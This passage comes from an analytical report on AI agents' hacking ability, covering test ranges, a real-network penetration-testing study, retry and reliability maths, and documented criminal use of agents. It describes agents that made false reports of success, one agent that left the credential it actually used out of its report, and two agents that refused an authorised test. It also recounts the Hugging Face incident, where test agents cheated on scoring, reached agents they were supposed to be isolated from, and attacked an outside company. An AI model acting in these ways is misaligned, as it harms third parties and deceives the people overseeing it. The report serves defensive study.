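| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Better than a user of the public version could expect, but a fair guide to an equally capable model without safeguards |
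| No person or AI system responded to intrusions | Easier than a monitored network |
| A set-up error exposed internal systems | Easier, because the models could skip the outward-facing machines |
| AISI turned off one group of Windows protections, which worked poorly in the simulation | Easier than a network that uses them |
| The machines had only updates from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully updated network, though many companies are further behind |
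| AISI set one narrow goal | Easier, because a real attacker must also work out what is valuable and then take or encrypt it |
| The network was small and had no clutter of old systems | Both ways: less to search, but fewer forgotten weak points |
| There were no cloud systems | Unclear: most companies rely on them, and they present different obstacles and openings |
| There were no real users | Mostly harder: no employees to deceive and no careless habits to exploit, though also nobody to notice something odd |
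| The models had no internet access | Harder, because they could not look anything up |
| The models had fixed budgets and no human guidance | Harder: AISI thinks that more computing, a better scaffold or a person steering could improve the results |

AISI had meant the models to break into outward-facing machines first and work inwards, but the set-up error let them reach protected internal services directly. Zero Energy therefore mainly tested what an agent can do from inside a network, as the earlier ranges did.

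GPT-6 Astra might well have broken in from outside the network, since it has found and exploited new flaws in real products on FrontierCyber. AISI plans to test whether models can do this by giving the next version of the range two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold.

The effect of the missing Windows protections is harder to judge. They might have blocked the route the models used, or the models might have found another. Running the range again with the protections on would show which, but AISI would first have to make them work in the simulation.

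AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A criminal could correct an agent's mistakes or tell it which systems matter, so the two together may be more dangerous than either alone.

The conditions that made the task easier seem to outweigh those that made it harder. A real company with the same design, the protections missing from the task and no exposed internal systems would be a harder target, even if nobody were monitoring it. But few companies have a design that good.

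### Scenarios taken from real incidents

An agent's perfect record on one network may be weak evidence of how it would do on others. Irregular tests a wider range of operations. Its *CyScenarioBench* explains how the firm studies a real incident, identifies the decisions and constraints the attackers faced, and maps these as an *attack tree*, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. The firm then builds a new environment around the tree. The scenarios are private, so a model can't have memorised the solutions.

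CyScenarioBench's environments include simulated employees, old systems, inconsistent settings, and monitoring tools that react to an attacker's actions, all of which AISI's ranges lack. The employees respond to attempts to deceive them, and some are warier than others. The old systems and inconsistent settings give the agent more to explore and more ways to go wrong. These features make CyScenarioBench somewhat closer to a defended network, though scripted reactions are not the same as those of a person who becomes suspicious and investigates. Irregular acknowledges that its simulations can't fully reproduce how defenders and other people behave.

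On these ten long scenarios, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nine of them at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. If all ten count equally, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about two thirds of the time on those nine.

The same model solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so some of Irregular's scenarios are apparently harder for it than AISI's hardest network, or at least less predictable. It is hard to say why, because the two tests differ in many ways. Possible reasons include Irregular's reacting tools and wary employees, and differences in budgets and in what counts as success. Whatever the cause, 11 out of 11 on one network is a poor estimate of the model's success rate on networks in general.

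### Staying hidden

Irregular also gives models 22 short challenges in three areas, which it calls Atomic Challenges. These separate the ability to get in from the ability to avoid defences:

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. It succeeded on every attempt in the two areas other than evasion, so the two challenges it never solved must both be evasion challenges. Inconsistency is therefore only part of its problem with evasion.

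A gain of one point is too small to distinguish from no change, especially on so few challenges. But the same model more than doubled its predecessor's score on CyScenarioBench. Evasion may be a separate skill that doesn't improve just because a model gets better at breaking in. An agent often can't tell whether someone has noticed it, so it gets much less feedback on evasion than on exploits.

Another possibility is that developers have had little reason to improve evasion. AISI's ranges impose no penalty for setting off alerts, and most other tests reward only reaching the goal. If that is the main reason, evasion could improve quickly once someone trains a model for it, and defenders couldn't count on the score staying flat. Results from two models aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

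The 52% also doesn't measure how likely an agent is to stay hidden on a real network, because each challenge is short and self-contained, while an intruder has to avoid notice throughout an operation that may last many hours. However, many real networks have much weaker monitoring than a test of evasion would.

### Agents against professionals on a real network

Simulations can leave out things that a real network may contain, such as forgotten machines, odd configurations and thousands of computers irrelevant to the goal. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, by Justin Lin and colleagues at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI, describes an experiment on a real network. A *penetration test* is an attack that the owner of a system has authorised to find its weaknesses.

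The target was a large research university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The university scanned it for known flaws every month and set deadlines for fixing them. Ten professionals each received $2,000, an account with a student's permissions and four days of access. The researchers asked them to work for at least ten hours.

Lin and colleagues gave the same target to six existing agents and to ARTEMIS, a scaffold they built. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises the work, assigns tasks to any number of helper agents, and passes their findings to a separate module that checks whether they are real. They tested ARTEMIS with GPT-5 alone and with a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They counted only ARTEMIS's first ten hours of work, to match the professionals.

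Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and for its seriousness:

| Participant | Findings reported | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
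| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS with mixed models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. This result doesn't depend much on the scoring system, which involves some arbitrary choices. ARTEMIS would still have come second if only seriousness had counted, and third if only difficulty had.

The other three existing agents reported nothing because two refused the task and one stalled early. The scaffold made a large difference even with the same model. GPT-5 outperformed five professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's Codex, and none in CyAgent, a simpler research scaffold.

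The agents made false reports much more often than the professionals. Two of the professionals' 71 findings were wrong, compared with 2 of 11 for ARTEMIS with mixed models and 5 of 11 with GPT-5. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page. Such a mistake wastes an attacker's time. On a monitored network it can also raise the risk of detection, because the agent may go on to attempt things that can't work, and someone could notice each failed attempt.

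The agents and the professionals also missed different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required using a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS handled badly. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers refused to load its page. ARTEMIS could also use up to eight helpers to follow several leads at once, while one professional noted a promising weakness and never came back to it.

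Lin and colleagues investigated why ARTEMIS had missed some flaws that people had found. They gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying strength about four of these flaws, and it found each one at least once. They concluded that it had trouble recognising where to look but could usually carry out the attack once it had found the right place.

After finding a flaw, the best professionals tended to use it to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. The scoring encouraged ARTEMIS's approach to some extent, because it rewarded separate findings and set no final goal. The experiment therefore shows that agents could find real weaknesses on a large live network, but it didn't test whether they could take it over.

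Every human professional found at least one critical flaw that gave administrator-level access to some system, even though the university regularly scanned its network and had rules for installing updates. If other large organisations are similar, a real network may give an intruder more ways in than Zero Energy does, although AISI designed Zero Energy to be difficult and this university had to keep thousands of machines available for research.

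The models in the experiment are now badly out of date. The most recent was GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of Cybench, on which Mythos later got a perfect score. When the paper appeared in December 2025, no model had yet finished The Last Ones. Current models would probably rank higher, make fewer false reports and do better at following one flaw to the next, so the experiment is not good evidence of what agents cannot do today.

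The experiment's limits as a test of defence still apply. The university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Ten people and a handful of agent runs are also too few to firmly conclude whether people or agents perform better.

### How much defence makes a difference

There is strong evidence that agents can take over small, weakly defended networks. Models from two companies have finished The Last Ones without human help, starting from access to the network. AISI concluded in April that Mythos could attack such networks, and later models are more capable. It is less certain that agents can take over large networks, because AISI's ranges are small and the university experiment did not have takeover as its goal. A larger network takes longer to explore, but it usually also has more neglected machines.

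Zero Energy shows that an AI can take over a hardened network that nobody is watching under the conditions of the test, but not how often a takeover would succeed elsewhere. All the successes come from one network and two closely related models from the same company, and the set-up error and the missing protections helped the models by an unknown amount. AISI expects to test other companies' models on the range, which would show whether the ability is widespread. Testing the same models on several hardened networks with different designs would give a better idea of how many real companies are at risk.

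None of these tests settles whether an agent can take over a network that has active defenders. Defenders seem to have an advantage, because evasion scores were flat and the university's staff had to let through actions they would normally have stopped. But AISI's models had no reason to avoid detection, so their noisy behaviour on its ranges is weak evidence that they couldn't.

Time may matter as much as stealth. If GPT-6.2 Astra began a typical Zero Energy run at six in the evening, it would finish at about half past nine the next morning. A round-the-clock security team would have many chances to notice it and cut off its access, but staff who first check alerts at nine in the morning would have about half an hour. GPT-6 Astra is much slower but would still finish within a weekend.

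## Whether cheap repetition makes up for unreliability

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, but most agents fail hard tests at least some of the time. An attempt may cost only a few dollars, so an attacker whose tool fails can try again. Whether retrying works, and so whether unreliability protects potential victims, depends on why the attempts fail and what happens after a failure.

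### How small errors add up

Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as on AISI's range The Last Ones, and an agent has the same chance of completing each step whatever happened before. Its chance of finishing is the chance per step multiplied by itself 32 times:

0.95³² ≈ 19%

0.99³² ≈ 72%

Agents are less likely to finish longer tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of finishing falls below half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

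That paper treats the calculation only as a baseline. An agent can notice and fix a mistake, which makes the simple figure too pessimistic, but one mistake can also lead to another. When GPT-4, now a very old model, edited computer code, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one had failed. Some of that gap may exist because edits fail more often on hard tasks. In another set of 2,518 runs, agents rarely caught their own errors.

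The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord has since changed his mind and thinks the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. The runs that last longest are mostly on easy tasks, so the average failure rate appears to fall even if the rate within each task is constant. Predicting success on a long attack from results on shorter ones is therefore risky.

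### What another attempt can fix

An agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But an average success rate of 30% across many targets can arise in very different ways:

| How the failures are distributed | Targets taken with one attempt each | Targets taken with ten attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Every target falls in 30% of attempts | 30% | 97% |
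| Half fall in 60% of attempts, half never fall | 30% | 50% |
| Three in ten always fall, the rest never fall | 30% | 30% |

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general rule of calculating pass@k separately for each problem and then averaging the results. Applying the formula to the average success rate instead overestimates pass@k whenever some problems are harder than others. As attempts accumulate, the problems still unsolved are increasingly those with almost no chance of success. The average can therefore improve much more slowly than the result on any one problem, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds.

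Agents fail some tasks on every attempt and others only on some attempts. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work rather than hacking, gave models eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, Google's Gemini never solved six of the tasks. It solved the other 19 at least once, for a pass@8 of 76%, but it solved no task on all eight attempts.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on customer service and general assistant tasks. They found that agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it consistently, and that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of model releases. Inconsistency is a serious defect if a company wants an agent to issue refunds unsupervised. An attacker who can retry freely would rather have an agent that fails sometimes than one that fails every time, because another attempt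 might succeed.

*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research and Irregular, provides some direct evidence from hacking. It tested three models from 2025 on ten challenges based on real incidents. On three of the challenges, agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs, at about $2 a run. The testers counted these three as solved because four or five runs would probably be enough, and so few were unlikely to raise an alarm. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 83% at a 30% success rate and 99% at a 60% rate.

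On another challenge, every run failed. The solution depended on information published elsewhere, and the agents kept attacking the website itself. More runs of the same agents would probably have failed for the same reason.

Attempts can share other causes of failure too:

- **The target may have no weakness that the agent can use.** The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that nine leading models all scored zero on one genuine, previously unseen flaw. If each had an independent 30% chance, all nine would fail only about 4% of the time.
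- **The agent may start with misleading information.** Wiz Research and Irregular gave an agent a partial list of places to investigate after a real intrusion. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour without leaving that list. A person who searched more widely found the cause in about five minutes.

Changing the model or its instructions can therefore help more than repeating the same run. A longer attempt can also help more than several short ones. AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. Ten short attempts would have used as many tokens as the long one, but each would have had to start from the beginning.

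### Finding the right weakness and still failing

*Watching Agents Work*, a study presented at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in 2026, examined why agents fail. Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, ran open and closed models against 54 simulated websites, with minimal instructions and no access to the sites' source code. He then read the records of 54 failed runs by hand. In 46 of them, the model had attacked the right weakness but could not complete the attack. Only one run failed because the model had not found the weakness.

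Many of the mistakes were mundane. One model named the right flaw and technique three times in 40 turns, but did something else each time. Another worked out the whole attack but got one character wrong in a request. A third read the correct address from a file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong one.

A fresh run might well avoid a mistyped character. But the 24 misdirected requests show that repeated tries within a run can be far from independent, because the agent carries its mistake from one try to the next.

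Koyalwar argues that a score cannot show whether a model lacks an ability or the test failed to bring it out. Koyalwar's two methods of estimating how many failures were of each kind gave results that differed by a factor of about five. The study therefore supports the claim that these models usually recognised the weakness, but not that they could have exploited it.

The study also suggests how much using several models can help. Kimi K3, the best open model, solved 45 of the 54 targets. Three other sets of runs with open models solved seven of the nine it missed, bringing the total to 52. Some of those seven may have been solved because of the extra attempts rather than differences between the models.

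### How much ten runs can show

AISI's first result for Mythos on The Last Ones, 3 successes in 10 attempts, does not mean that its true success rate was 30%. The *true rate* is the share it would solve over a very large number of runs under the same conditions. A standard calculation, the 95% Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well:

| Result | True rates that fit |
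|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The ranges for 3 and 6 successes overlap a lot, so the newer version of Mythos, which succeeded 6 times, may have improved by less than the difference in scores. Even a model that never succeeds in ten attempts could have a true success rate of one in five. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 is strong evidence that it usually solves Zero Energy, but a model that fails one run in ten would get a perfect score about 28% of the time.

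These intervals allow only for luck in repeating the same test, not for differences between networks.

### What an attempt costs

Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per solve on Zero Energy was about $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50.

Because both models solved every run they completed, each run's cost was also the cost of a success. For a less reliable agent, the average cost of a success is roughly

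cost per attempt ÷ success rate

so a model that cost $168 per attempt and succeeded 30% of the time would cost $560 per success. This works only if the attempts are independent. If the agent can never succeed against a given target, more spending will not help.

A low price per attempt can therefore be misleading. According to The Decoder, a range run of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones with that budget, so the $85 paid for only partial progress. A fairer comparison uses individual tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved reliably, which cost about $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

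All these figures cover only the cost of using the model. Wiz Research and Irregular note that a real operation also has to pay for building the agent, adapting it to the target and any human supervision. In their test, agents given a wide area to search instead of one website found fewer of the flaws, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

### False reports of success

Repetition also helps less if nobody knows which attempts worked. In a hacking puzzle, finding the hidden flag shows that an attempt succeeded. Without a clear sign of success, agents in the Wiz Research and Irregular tests tended to report weaknesses that weren't there and exaggerate minor ones. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the agent sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work.

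A low false alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a company has an agent check 1,000 systems, of which 50 have a serious weakness. The agent reports 45 of the 50, but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 950. Of the 140 reports the company gets, 95 are false.

An agent's own confidence may not help much in telling its successful attempts from its failed ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models had generally become better at this on customer service tasks, but not on general assistant tasks.

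A report can also mislead when the agent did get the flag. In one of Koyalwar's runs, the model was already exploiting the intended weakness when it came across an exposed credential and used that instead. Its final report described an ordinary success without mentioning the credential. A defender who relied on the report could have fixed the wrong thing.

An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends accepting a finding only if it produces a verifiable change, then having a person or a second set of tools reproduce it from a clean start. Automated checks can handle many simple questions, such as whether a login works, but people still have to judge less clear-cut ones, such as how much a weakness matters. Attempts that take few resources to run can therefore create a lot of checking work, mostly for defenders.

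### One watched target or many weak ones

On a monitored network, a failure can end the attack. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance per attempt, and d is the chance that defenders notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out for good. If the attempts are otherwise independent, the chance of ever succeeding, however many times the agent tries, is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × d)

With no defenders, an attacker who keeps trying has a 100% chance of eventually breaking in. If defenders catch one failed attempt in ten, the chance falls to 81%, and if they catch half, it falls to 46%. If they catch nine in ten, it is 32%, barely higher than for a single attempt. Even a moderately alert security team can therefore remove much of the benefit of repetition. The calculation probably understates the defenders' advantage, because it ignores the chance that they also catch a successful break-in before it does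 harm.

Unreliability limits harm most when an attacker wants one particular, closely monitored target, such as a bank with a security team on duty all night. The attacker can't switch to an easier victim, repeated attempts may fail for the same reason, and each failure may alert someone. This protection weakens as agents improve, because an agent that succeeds on its first attempt leaves no earlier failures to alert the security team, which would have to catch the attack in progress.

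An agent's unreliability gives much less protection to a large number of weak, unwatched systems. An agent that fails on 95 out of 100 of them still gets into five, and the failures may use only some of the attacker's computing time. It matters little to the attacker whether the agent would get into the same five every time. Fixing known flaws and having someone respond to alarms protect such systems better than relying on the agent to fail.

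## What attackers have done with AI so far

An unreliable agent can still be useful to someone who attacks many weak systems, and published reports suggest that some attackers now use agents this way. Most of these reports come from AI companies and security firms, which see only part of an attack and often sell products that are more attractive when attacks seem frightening. The reports vary widely in how well they establish what the AI did by itself and whether the attack worked.

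### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins, banned the accounts it found and notified the organisations affected.

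The attackers built a framework that split each operation into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude. People chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted stolen data by its likely value to an intelligence service. A person had to approve before Claude went from studying a target to attacking it, before it used stolen passwords to get further into a network, and when the final decision was made about what data to take.

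Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a shorter summary published with the report, the company says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Claude also invented results, claiming to have passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

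If "a handful" means about five, the attackers got into roughly one in six of their 30 targets. An intelligence service may be happy with any five if all 30 are valuable. The attackers might have got into more if Anthropic hadn't interrupted the campaign. Nobody knows how the same group would have done without AI, so we can't tell whether AI improved its success rate.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

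Outside security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers or fingerprints of their files. Other defenders use these to search their own networks for the same intruder. Without them, outsiders could not confirm the campaign or connect it to a known group. Anthropic also did not explain why it thought the group behind the campaign was Chinese.

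Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so some people outside the company could probably check parts of its account, but private sharing doesn't help other readers judge the evidence. The attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools, so publishing fingerprints of those tools would have helped other defenders less than usual, but publishing server addresses would still have been useful.

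Critics also doubted the 80–90% figure. Anthropic inferred it from the number, speed and pattern of requests to Claude, which at the busiest times came several times a second. No person could type that fast, so the operation must have been automated. But that doesn't establish how much of the planning Claude did, because ordinary scanning programs also work at that speed, and the attackers' own framework kept track of each attack and managed the move from one phase to the next.

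The figure also depends on what counts as work. In the two examples for which Anthropic gives times, people did between about 1% and 14% of the work measured in hours, but they made all of the decisions to go ahead. They also built the framework, and the estimate may leave out that effort entirely because Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude.

Palo Alto Networks (2025) was more impressed, calling Claude's coordination of ordinary tools across several phases of an attack a sophisticated technical advance, with "negligible human supervision". It also argued that companies need AI agents to fight AI agents, though it sells security products and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Still, the critics' objections don't rule out that coordinating existing tools in this way was new.

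Investigators have had better evidence in some later cases. In July 2026 Unit 42, the threat research arm of Palo Alto Networks, described a campaign by a Chinese-speaking attacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that the investigators had read the attacker's configuration files and instructions to the model, and could see the attacker trying various attacks. With such records, investigators can see what the person asked for and what the model did. Anthropic's critics could not check this in the 2025 case.

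### An attack with nobody in the loop

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced in its quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. Two months earlier, according to SiliconANGLE, the group had said it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

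*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google calls "exploit_agent". It monitors security fixes for widely used software, infers from each fix what was wrong with the old version, then writes an exploit and uses it. Its victims are therefore likely to be organisations that are slow to install updates. Data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

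"Fully automated" refers only to the intrusion. People still built the system and gave it access to AI models. But unlike the operators in Anthropic's case, they didn't have to approve each attack, so the number of attacks no longer depends on how many decisions a few people can make in a day.

Otto does not say how many websites the system broke into or what the attackers gained. The case is good evidence that attackers can automate the whole process, but not that the process works well. Google's evidence about who did it is also thin. It calls the attackers Russian-speaking because their code contains Russian comments, which anyone can ask an AI model to write, and it does not name a group or a state.

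Google observed that tools of this kind sacrifice stealth for speed and leave many traces. This fits Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at breaking in but no better at evading detection.

Writing exploits quickly also produces many that do not work. After the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Counting the exploits would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger from these flaws, although one working exploit is enough to attack every website that has not installed the fix.

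In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* said that the company had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google may have prevented this by finding it first. SiliconANGLE later called this the first "confirmed" case, which makes the evidence look firmer than Google had claimed.

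### People get in, agents take over

Eight days after Google's announcement, Unit 42 published *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), a study of more than ten campaigns from July to September 2026. The targets included governments, manufacturers, hotels and schools. According to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026), the attackers in every campaign got a foothold through a vulnerable web application, then handed it to an agent. A person set the goal, such as reaching the payment system, and made the strategic decisions. The agent explored the network, collected passwords, gained higher privileges and moved from machine to machine.

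In these attacks, people chose the goal and carried out the initial break-in. AISI's cyber ranges leave out the same two steps, so they match how attackers currently use agents more closely than they first appear to.

The median gap between commands was about 17 times shorter when an agent was in control (1.4 seconds) than when a person was (23.9 seconds). In one attack, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, but that activity was spread over two days. Another campaign lasted 12 days. An attack as a whole does not become 17 times faster if the agent spends most of its time waiting for a person's decisions.

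They were also persistent. In one campaign, an agent tried five ways of gaining higher privileges in turn as earlier attempts failed. They mostly used well-known tools and published flaws instead of zero-days. An organisation that had installed its updates and monitored for bursts of unusual activity would have had a reasonable chance of stopping them.

The agents left distinctive traces in every campaign, including headings that organised their commands. In more than half of the campaigns, they also left notes explaining their reasoning. Other agents may not leave such traces, because Unit 42 may have recognised these campaigns partly by the traces and, if so, would have missed agents that left fewer.

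Unit 42 published a separate report on 12 November. The title of Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) suggests that the AI worked alone, but EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) says that human operators ran the 25 operations. Both can be accurate if people started the operations and agents carried them out. Comparisons between cases are more reliable when the reader first checks what each writer means by "autonomous."

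The 25 operations targeted at least 19 organisations, and the attackers gained access or retrieved data at ten of them. These figures show that agents get into real organisations fairly often. They don't establish that agents became three times as successful in a year, even though ten of 19 is a much higher rate than "a handful" out of 30. Unit 42 could not link every operation to a target, so there may have been more than 19 targets, and "access" might mean anything from a neglected web server to a chip company's designs.

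Some attackers seem to want many targets. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites, and its headline gives the cost as $50.

### Counting the incidents

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, has tried to collect every published case of attackers using AI. He introduced the resulting ledger, *AI Hacking Incidents*, in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026). By 17 November 2026, it listed 289 operations since the start of 2023 in which attackers had used AI or were credibly suspected of using it. AI ran 25 of them on its own and 67 semi-autonomously, and it assisted a person in the other 197.

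| Year | Reported operations | AI ran the attack, alone or semi-autonomously |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The ledger includes frauds as well as network break-ins. In some of these frauds, criminals cloned a relative's voice or faked a video call from a company director, which takes little or no hacking skill. Each operation has one entry, whether it was a single failed phone call or a series of attacks on 30 organisations.

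Miessler grades the evidence that AI was used in each case. He rates 146 cases "confirmed", meaning the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator has said that AI was used and has evidence such as recovered instructions to a model. Another 110 have "strong" evidence, meaning a credible firm has inferred the use of AI from clues such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are "suspected".

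A "confirmed" grade applies only to whether the attackers used AI, not to how much the AI did by itself or whether the attack succeeded. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 cases, so readers must rely on one organisation's account for most of them.

A larger problem is *reporting bias*, which arises when some kinds of attack are more likely than others to appear in published reports. An attack enters the public record only if someone notices it, recognises the AI's part in it and publishes an account. Investigators can easily recognise an agent that works at inhuman speed, but they may find no sign that a person asked a chatbot for advice. Suppose that in one year attackers use AI as an assistant in 1,000 attacks and let agents run another 100. If investigators recognise and report 5% of the assisted attacks and 50% of the agent-run ones, they will publish 50 reports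 of each kind. Agents will seem to run half of all attacks involving AI, when they run about 9%.

(These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. The ledger itself warns that its counts show "what got noticed and written up".)

Reporting bias can also create a false trend. After Anthropic's report in November 2025, investigators had more reason to look for agents, and security firms had more reason to publish what they found, so the number of reports could have risen even if attackers had changed nothing. This is unlikely to explain the whole increase from 0 cases in 2024 to 79 in 2026, because few attackers could have got an agent to do this work in 2024, and agents improved greatly over that period. Agent-run attacks have almost certainly become more common, but we can't tell from the ledger by how much.

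The bias can also hide attacks. Attacks using AI go unrecorded when a careful group conceals its use of AI or the victim never finds out. AI companies can monitor only their own services, and nobody monitors a model that an attacker has downloaded. The figures for the last few months are probably too low because investigations take time.

Analysts give different impressions of how much attackers use AI. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, as assuming that every attacker now benefits from AI in some way. Piazza said in an interview with Unit 42, before the firm's November reports, that AI-assisted campaigns looked more prominent in the media than they really were. Both could be right if most attackers use AI for small tasks and the minority who let it run attacks get most of the attention.

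Miessler also tracks free, open-source software for running offensive agents. Of 154 such tools, 14 have appeared in real attacks by 26 groups, and seven have links to confirmed breaches. The group in Anthropic's report built its own framework, but attackers evidently don't have to. The other 140 tools may be unpopular with attackers, or investigators may not have recognised them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

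In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although no malicious user had asked them to. They were among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, the benchmark that tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents were working on ExploitGym's impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart made contact with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

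The agents were extremely persistent but not always sensible. They spent days trying to get around a check they expected the scoring system to make. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented that check, and the agents could have passed with answers they already had. A criminal's agent might waste effort in the same way, but it could still harm the company it attacked in the meantime.

The agents also operated on a far larger scale than an ordinary criminal group. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, divided the work among themselves, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to find information useful to the others. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. OpenAI was paying for the computing, whereas a criminal would have to pay for hundreds of agents or steal access to them. METR's researchers used about $400,000 worth of free model access just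 to analyse what had happened.

The agents' heavy activity was conspicuous, yet they had been exchanging messages for more than two days when the attack on Hugging Face began. The criminal campaigns that Google and Unit 42 described also left traces that helped investigators afterwards but did not always help the victims in time.

The evidence about the agents is much more detailed than for any criminal attack. METR had a record of the messages and about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Its three researchers could not read all of this in their six days on OpenAI's premises, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack,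 and METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, as The Decoder reports.

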